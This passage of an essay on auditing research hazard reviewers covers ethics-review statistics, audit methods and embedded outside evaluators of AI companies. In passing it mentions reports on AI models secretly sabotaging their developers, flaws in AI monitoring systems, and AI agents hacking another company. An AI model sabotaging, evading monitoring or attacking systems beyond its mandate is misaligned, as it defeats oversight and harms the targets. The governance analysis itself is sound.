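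The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs conferences on language technology, had similar results in 2024. According to its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, the ethics chairs sent 75 for a full review, and the committee recommended rejecting 4.

The organisers intended rejections to be rare. Bengio and colleagues describe the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". In 2021 the organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, and all eight were revised enough to get in. They rejected one paper because there wasn't enough time to make the necessary changes before the deadline. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2024) still said rejection was for rare situations and gross violations, and that authors could then revise and resubmit.

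Most of these reviews were not about hazards, because technical reviewers also flagged papers for bias, missing consent, copyright problems and plagiarism. In both 2021 and 2023, about a fifth of the papers flagged in the main track raised concerns about harmful applications. The cases closest to hazard review involved researchers who had attacked products in public use without first warning the companies responsible.

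Changes in the flag rate are also weak evidence about the papers. The rate fell in 2023, when the organisers began requiring main-track reviewers to name a specific concern. In 2022, reviewers had flagged 80 of 362 main-track papers without naming any. The organisers took the lower rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the new requirement could also have lowered it. The rate rose again in 2024 to its highest level yet.

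Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS risk little blame for clearing a hazardous paper or objecting to a safe one. They are anonymous to authors, nobody will trace a decision to them if someone misuses a paper years later, and a rejected author can put the paper online the same day. Their decisions therefore show how reviewers behave when blame is weak, although the organisers' preference for advice over rejection also affects the results. Ethics review led to very few rejections. In 2021, 202 of the flagged papers had two ethics reviewers. Both saw a problem in about 39% of these papers, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the rest.

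The technical reviewers were even less consistent about which papers to flag. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the committees were responding to something in the papers.

Some of those flags were mistakes, such as papers that a reviewer just found badly presented. Suppose 39% were genuine, which is about 9 on each list, and that these included the 3 shared papers. Each committee would then have caught a third of the genuine cases the other found. The standard estimate of a total from two independent searches is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here gives 27 genuine cases. The two committees together would have found 15 of them and missed 12. An overlap of 3 papers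 is far too small for a reliable estimate. But in both 2021 and 2022 the organisers also searched submissions for keywords late in the process, and found papers with clear ethical problems that none of the technical reviewers had flagged.

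## How to audit hazard reviewers

The NeurIPS organisers learned how much their reviewers had missed by examining some papers twice. A company can check its hazard reviewers in similar ways, though most methods detect one kind of mistake much better than the other. A convenient test case for these methods is the laboratory in the theoretical models, where Ruth, the blame-averse reviewer, blocked 50 of 200 papers a year.

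### A log with reasons and probabilities

The simplest tool is a log. For every paper, the reviewer records her decision, her reason for it, and how likely she thinks the paper is to do harm. She should classify the reason as danger, embarrassment or competition, so that nobody later counts a paper withheld to protect a trade secret as a prevented attack. She should write down the probability before she hears what her managers want.

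If reviewers honestly log each decision and their estimate of the paper's chance of harm, an auditor can find papers blocked or cleared against policy without rereading them. For example, if company policy is to block papers with more than a 1% chance of harm, an overcautious reviewer might have logged 40 blocked papers at 0.5%, while one who clears everything to avoid authors' protests might have logged ten cleared papers at 3%.

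But reviewers can adjust their estimates. Ruth could write 2% beside each of her 40 papers, and events would hardly ever contradict her. Even if the laboratory published all 40 and every harm came to light, the chance of seeing no harm would be 45% if the true risk per paper were 2%, and 82% if it were 0.5%. A year without harm would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right, so only another reader's estimate can check hers.

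The log should also include the date each paper arrived, any cuts, and any request for another opinion. Otherwise a reviewer can block a paper by leaving it in a queue, as American agencies do with classified documents when they miss their deadlines. A record of reading time would help detect rubber-stamping, although a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

### Blind second reviews

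In a blind second review, an auditor draws papers at random, removes the first reviewer's verdict and notes, and asks a second reviewer to decide. The sample should include both blocked and cleared papers, because a second reviewer who knows that every paper was blocked may guess what the auditor expects.

Suppose the auditor draws 20 of the 50 blocked papers, and the second reviewer would have published 16 of them, or 80%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. That interval is for the reviewer's habits in general. If the laboratory only wants to know about that year's 50 blocks, the range is narrower, from 31 to 45 papers, because the sample includes 40% of them. Either way, a day or two of reading per paper is enough to show that the two reviewers apply very different standards.

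A disagreement between two reviewers doesn't show which of them is right. The second reviewer may be more lenient because nobody will blame her if the paper does harm, or because she spent less time thinking about how criminals could use it. In Ruth's laboratory, 40 of the 50 blocked papers were worth publishing, so a perfect auditor would overturn about 16 of every 20. But a careless auditor with no experience of attackers could overturn the same number. The company should send the disputed papers to a third person, who sees both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them or which verdict came first. If she sides with the second reviewer nearly every time, overblocking becomes the likelier explanation, though all three could share a blind spot.

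Second reviewers may also overturn decisions by mistake. If only 5 of the 50 blocks were needless and a second reviewer judged 80% of papers correctly, she would overturn 4 of those 5 and 9 of the 45 justified blocks. The overturn rate would be 26%, although only 10% of the blocks were mistakes. Such errors might explain an overturn rate of 20% or 30%, but not one of 80%.

Cleared papers are harder to audit because harmful ones are rare. If the second reviewer reads 60 cleared papers and finds nothing harmful, the auditor can rule out a harm rate above about 5%, assuming the reviewer would recognise any harmful paper. If the reviewer would recognise only half of them, the limit rises to nearly 10%.

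| Cleared papers reread, none harmful | Harm rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Years needed at 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 4.9% | 1 |
| 300 | Above 1.0% | 5 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 50 |

If one cleared paper in 1,000 is harmful, an auditor must check about 3,000 cleared papers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is harmful. A laboratory that clears 150 papers a year would take 20 years to clear that many.

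Audits work much better when they look for bad judgement than when they look for harm. Suppose Tom clears all 200 papers he reviews, including ten that each have a 3% chance of causing harm. A random sample of 60 would probably contain no harmful paper, but it has a 97% chance of including at least one of those ten, and on average it includes three. A second reviewer who objects to any paper with more than a 1% chance of harm would object to every one of them. She should judge whether each paper was too risky to clear on the evidence available at the time, even if it caused no harm.

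### Two reviewers on the same paper

A laboratory can also give some papers to two reviewers from the start to measure how much a decision depends on who makes it. Suppose two reviewers vet the same 200 papers and each blocks 50. Both block 30 of the papers, both clear 130, and they disagree on 40. They agree on 80% of the papers, but if each had blocked 50 at random, they would have agreed on 62.5% on average.

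If each paper has one right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong about each of the 40 disputed papers. The average reviewer therefore gets at least 20 of the 200 wrong. The number could be higher, because both reviewers may be wrong about papers on which they agree. Two reviewers who fear the same manager will tend to make the same mistakes.

A small change would make this a test of whether fear of blame distorts verdicts. The laboratory could toss a coin for each paper to decide whether the reviewer signs her verdict or gives it anonymously, with the company promising never to trace anonymous verdicts. Ruth blocks 25% of papers under her own name. If fear of blame is all that distorts her verdicts, she would block 5% anonymously. With 100 papers in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 10 points, so one year would be enough to detect it. If reviewers blocked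 more papers anonymously than under their own names, that would suggest they are clearing papers to please someone. The test fails if reviewers don't believe the promise of anonymity, and in a small company they might not.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases come closest to measuring harmful releases directly, because the auditor knows the answer in advance. Some airport X-ray machines use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message tells her that the weapon was artificial, and supervisors record how many she catches. The undercover test that fooled one of three American ethics boards in 2009 used the same idea.

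If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded dangerous papers, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. At the lower end, she would miss about two dangerous papers in five. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take around 300 seeded dangerous papers, more than the total number of papers the laboratory handles in a year.

Adding many test papers at once would also distort the measurement. Adding 30 to 200 real papers would make hazards far more common than they really are, and the rare-target effect suggests that reviewers would then be more alert than usual. Adding ten a year for three years would still give 30 results, but at a more realistic rate.

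The seeded test papers should include harmless ones with alarming titles. Otherwise, a reviewer who blocks everything would catch all 30 dangerous papers and get a perfect score. If several experts agree beforehand that a seeded paper is harmless, the auditor can be surer that blocking it was a mistake than with a real blocked paper.

Seeding also gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. In the earlier example, a reviewer would read a low-risk paper only if the penalty for a harmful release was as bad as 2,000 days of work, even assuming investigators always caught her. If the laboratory mixes ten dangerous and ten harmless seeds into its 200 papers, she has a 1 in 22 chance of getting a seed wrong each time she approves or blocks a paper unread. A penalty as bad as 22 days of work is enough to make reading worthwhile, and an employer can impose a penalty of about that size by cutting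 a bonus or giving a poor appraisal.

A seeded test can still measure the wrong skill. It can include only hazards that its designers have thought of, so a reviewer could score well on disguised hacking tools and miss a new kind of danger. Reviewers may also recognise a seeded paper because nobody in the company has heard of its authors. This is less of a problem when testing airport screeners, who check strangers' bags, than when testing hazard reviewers, who may know the people whose papers they read.

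### Looking back, and appeals

A look-back review re-examines a decision at a fixed later date. For a cleared paper, the examiners search for signs of misuse. For a blocked one, they ask whether anyone else has published the result, what happened next, and whether a safeguard now exists. If a company finds that a rival published the same method eight months after the block, it has a rough measure of the delay, as Wardell had for drugs.

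Suppose other groups publish 15 of the 50 blocked results within two years and no harm follows. This doesn't show that the blocks were needless, because the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still about 18%, far above a 1% blocking threshold. It does show that the blocks kept those 15 results secret for only a short time. The other 35 may be different, since the results that others reproduce quickly are the ones that were least worth blocking.

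To avoid outcome bias, the examiners should read the original file and give a verdict before they learn what happened. Their second verdict, given once they know the outcome, can help the laboratory improve its estimates, but it isn't a fair basis for judging the reviewer.

Appeals take auditors less work because authors find the mistakes, but they mostly detect needless blocks. A high success rate on appeal, like that of the American appeals panel for classified documents, doesn't measure how often the whole system makes mistakes.

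Appeal rates are more useful when compared with a second review of a random sample of blocks. If authors contest 5 of Ruth's 50 blocks and win 4, their success rate matches the 80% of sampled blocks that the second reviewer overturned, which suggests that authors who didn't appeal had equally good cases. Four papers would be published, but about 36 needless blocks would remain. To catch harmful releases as well, a company could let any employee with the right clearance object to an approval in the week before publication, since a later objection would come too late.

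### A protocol from July 2026

Navaie combined several of these tools in a procedure published in July 2026 as part of a proposed code for AI safety research. A committee decides each restriction. It includes at least the study's lead scientist, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team. The committee must still include a named outsider if the research claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe. Claims used to justify releasing a model need a standing board with recorded minutes, like an ethics board.

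The committee signs a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, summarising or controlled access would reduce the risk.
4. Which level of the disclosure ladder applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

If part of the request for a restriction is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. For each restriction imposed, a public log records its level, its date, the kinds of material withheld and the committee members' names, but not the material itself. Anyone can challenge a restriction, its continuation past its date, or the make-up of the committee. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

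This design usefully prevents a company from quietly forgetting a blocked paper, but it audits only mistaken restrictions, not mistaken clearances. The committee meets to approve restrictions, so it never sees a paper that nobody proposes to restrict, and the protocol doesn't require anyone to sign a reason for clearing a paper. Navaie separately wants journals and funders to check published work at random and to choose some major safety claims by lottery for independent verification. Neither check covers restrictions, so a restriction that nobody challenges goes unexamined until its date arrives.

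The template also has no space for the benefits lost by withholding a paper. The committee must estimate how much harm the paper could do, but not how many developers would have used it to repair their products. A committee could therefore complete all five parts honestly and still block a paper whose benefits were ten times as large as its dangers.

Having the lead scientist on the committee makes overblocking less likely because she usually wants to publish, but a junior safety reviewer may find it hard to contradict her. Up to half of an appeal committee can come from the original one, so some members may be judging their own decision.

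Navaie calls the code a well-specified proposal that nobody has validated. In the only test so far, two people used its scoring system to rate three research papers against eight principles and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. This doesn't show whether two committees would withhold the same paper.

### When naming reviewers makes decisions worse

Navaie argues that naming committee members will make them reason more carefully and give challengers a specific person to answer them. Experiments on accountability support the first claim only when people don't know their audience's views. A publicly named reviewer can guess the public's views fairly well, since people will ask why she let a paper through if it does harm.

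The economist Andrea Prat models a related problem in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), in which an expert wants to look able to an employer. Seeing the consequences of the expert's decision tends to help the employer. Seeing only the decision can make the employer worse off, because it gives the expert a reason to ignore her own information and do what people expect an able expert to do. Her decisions then get worse, and the employer finds it harder to tell whether she is able.

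Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five papers of a certain type is harmful. Half of all reviewers are able and always judge correctly, the others are right 70% of the time, and no reviewer knows which kind she is. Able reviewers block 20% of the papers and weaker ones block 38%, mostly through false alarms. If outsiders see only the verdict, a block lowers their estimate of the chance that she is able from 50% to 34%, and a clearance raises it to 56%. To protect her reputation, she would clear every paper, whatever she thinks of it. If four in five papers of that type were harmful, she would block every one for the same reason.

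Now suppose everyone eventually learns whether each paper was harmful. When her reading suggests danger, there is a 59% chance that the paper is harmful, so she is more likely to be proved right if she blocks it, and she follows her own judgement again.

Naming reviewers could therefore strengthen both habits described at the beginning, approving whatever looks routine and blocking whatever has an alarming title. The risk is greatest for blocked papers, because people usually never learn what publishing them would have done. The protocol makes this worse by publishing the names when the restriction begins, before there is any evidence about whether the decision was right. A company could instead give the names to the auditor at once and publish them after the look-back review, with the examiners' verdict. This would sacrifice some accountability, because the reviewer might have left by then.

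### Outside checks on withheld text

In all of these methods, the company audits itself. Outsiders have begun to check a related kind of decision, the redactions AI companies make in their own safety reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has compared the full and public versions of several Anthropic reports.

METR first assessed Anthropic's cuts to a public risk report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might secretly work against people. Anthropic asked METR to consider how much the company had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ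 between generations. METR judged them justified on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some withheld evidence about how much more capable the newer models might be, and Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

METR applied the same questions to five redacted passages in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and said that the public-safety passage should also mention the company's operational security. It thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. None of the five had much influence on its conclusions.

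An auditor could ask the same four questions about blocked papers, including whether "danger" was the real reason for a block, whether a summary would have been safe, and whether the missing material would change what readers believe. But these reviews covered only cuts that Anthropic had marked. METR didn't assess whether the company should have published other information it had shared only in private. Similarly, an auditor who reads edited papers won't see the projects that researchers abandoned after talking to a lawyer.

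### What evaluators may publish

In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the two sides had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. In an earlier trial, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They also couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't judge how much was missing. Both groups said they expected more openness in future.

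Hindustan Times describes tension inside OpenAI over a separate METR investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, worried that METR would see too little.

By mid-October, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced the next day. Six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and access to internal systems,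 but not customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the hidden text.

Anthropic gave other evaluators less freedom. It planned three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows the evidence to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

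The first results under these terms appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it hard for an outsider to accept or reject METR's reading.

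On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic therefore kept a great deal of evidence secret but could not suppress an unwelcome finding.

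OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators on 16 November. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce, another evaluator, announced a six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These terms improve on the summer trial, when the evaluators couldn't point out redactions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

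The researcher Ajeya Cotra objects to relying on this sort of arrangement at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of AI loss of control is too young for outsiders to "verify" a company's claims, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk, and that standards can't develop if the public must rely on opaque judgement. Her argument has some force for hazard review, which has no settled methods either. But a blocked paper may contain instructions that the public should not have, so complete openness is less realistic for hazard review than for evidence about a company's safety.

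### Changing what reviewers answer for

An audit changes little if managers keep punishing reviewers as before. Managers can start by judging reviewers on their procedure instead of the outcome, using the logged reasons for blocking or clearing each paper. The seeded cases guard against reviewers who follow the procedure mechanically.

A company should also record what the public loses from each block. The reviewer, or better a second person, writes a few lines on who would have used the paper and how soon someone else is likely to publish the result. Authors will exaggerate the loss and the estimates will be rough, but the company's leaders would still see a yearly total. In the earlier example, the public lost 20 units from Ruth's 40 needless blocks, and without such a record nobody in the laboratory would have had a reason to add up that loss.

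Deadlines also make delay visible, as the FDA's did after 1992, but the company has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses one. If the paper then goes out automatically, she can approve it by doing nothing, and if it stays blocked, she can stop it by doing nothing. It is safer to send a late paper to another reviewer and record that the first one was late, so that she can't approve or block it just by waiting. The rule should allow extensions for difficult papers, because hurried reviewers may approve work they would otherwise have questioned.

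Communications staff should still take part in the review, but they shouldn't be able to stop a paper by calling it dangerous, because people who understand attackers should make that judgement. If communications staff ask for a change to protect the company's reputation, the log should record that reason, and an executive who wants to block a paper on those grounds should do so under his own name. Under these rules, Google's lawyers might still have asked Nicholas Carlini to write "risks" instead of "dangers", but nobody could have counted the edit as a safety measure.

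### Auditors, seeds and leaks

Auditors may fear the same blame as reviewers. If an auditor overturns a block and the paper then helps a criminal, reporters will find both her name and the reviewer's in the file, and she will look worse because she overruled a warning. She avoids this risk by agreeing with the block. One solution is to treat the audit as a measurement, so that a paper whose block is overturned goes to a new panel instead of being published. The company can also report only aggregate results and test the auditors with seeded cases of their own.

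Outside auditors face a different pressure because they need good working relationships with the companies they audit. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this need affected the exercise. It let companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to readers. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which an evaluator with more to lose might not do.

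Auditors are harder to keep independent when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to the same announcement, there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way of funding them. Private ethics boards that competed for customers had a similar problem. A fund that many companies pay into, and that chooses the auditors, would weaken the link between a favorable report and the next contract.

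A seeded hazard can itself be dangerous, because a realistic paper on how to attack something may describe an attack that works. Auditors can reduce the danger by using old hazards that defenders have since dealt with, or by writing a paper with an error in its key step that only a careful test would reveal. The second kind still tests whether a reviewer notices an apparent danger, which is most of her job. Someone must also intercept any seeded paper she clears before it reaches a journal. Auditors should tell reviewers that some submissions are seeded, but not which ones, because reviewers who later learned of a secret test would distrust every unusual submission.

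The log may be the most dangerous document, because it lists every result the company thought too harmful to publish, with notes on how criminals could use it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. It also says that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only the researchers directly involved know about a company's unreleased models, which they refer to by codename.

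A company could divide its log in the same way. One part would hold only an entry number, the dates, the ground and the probability, which is enough to calculate block rates and draw a random sample. A separate file for each paper would describe the danger, so an auditor who drew 20 papers would open only those 20 files. The company could publish figures once a year, grouped by ground, so that no entry can be traced to a particular paper.

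Companies may worry more about the log being used in court. If a reviewer writes that a paper has a 0.5% chance of doing harm and it then does harm, a victim's lawyer will quote the figure. Reviewers who expect this will write vague reasons and low numbers, and the log will lose most of its value. A company could have its lawyers run the reviews so that the records are legally privileged, but Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes privileged information, and a similar exclusion in another company's agreement would keep the log from its auditors too.
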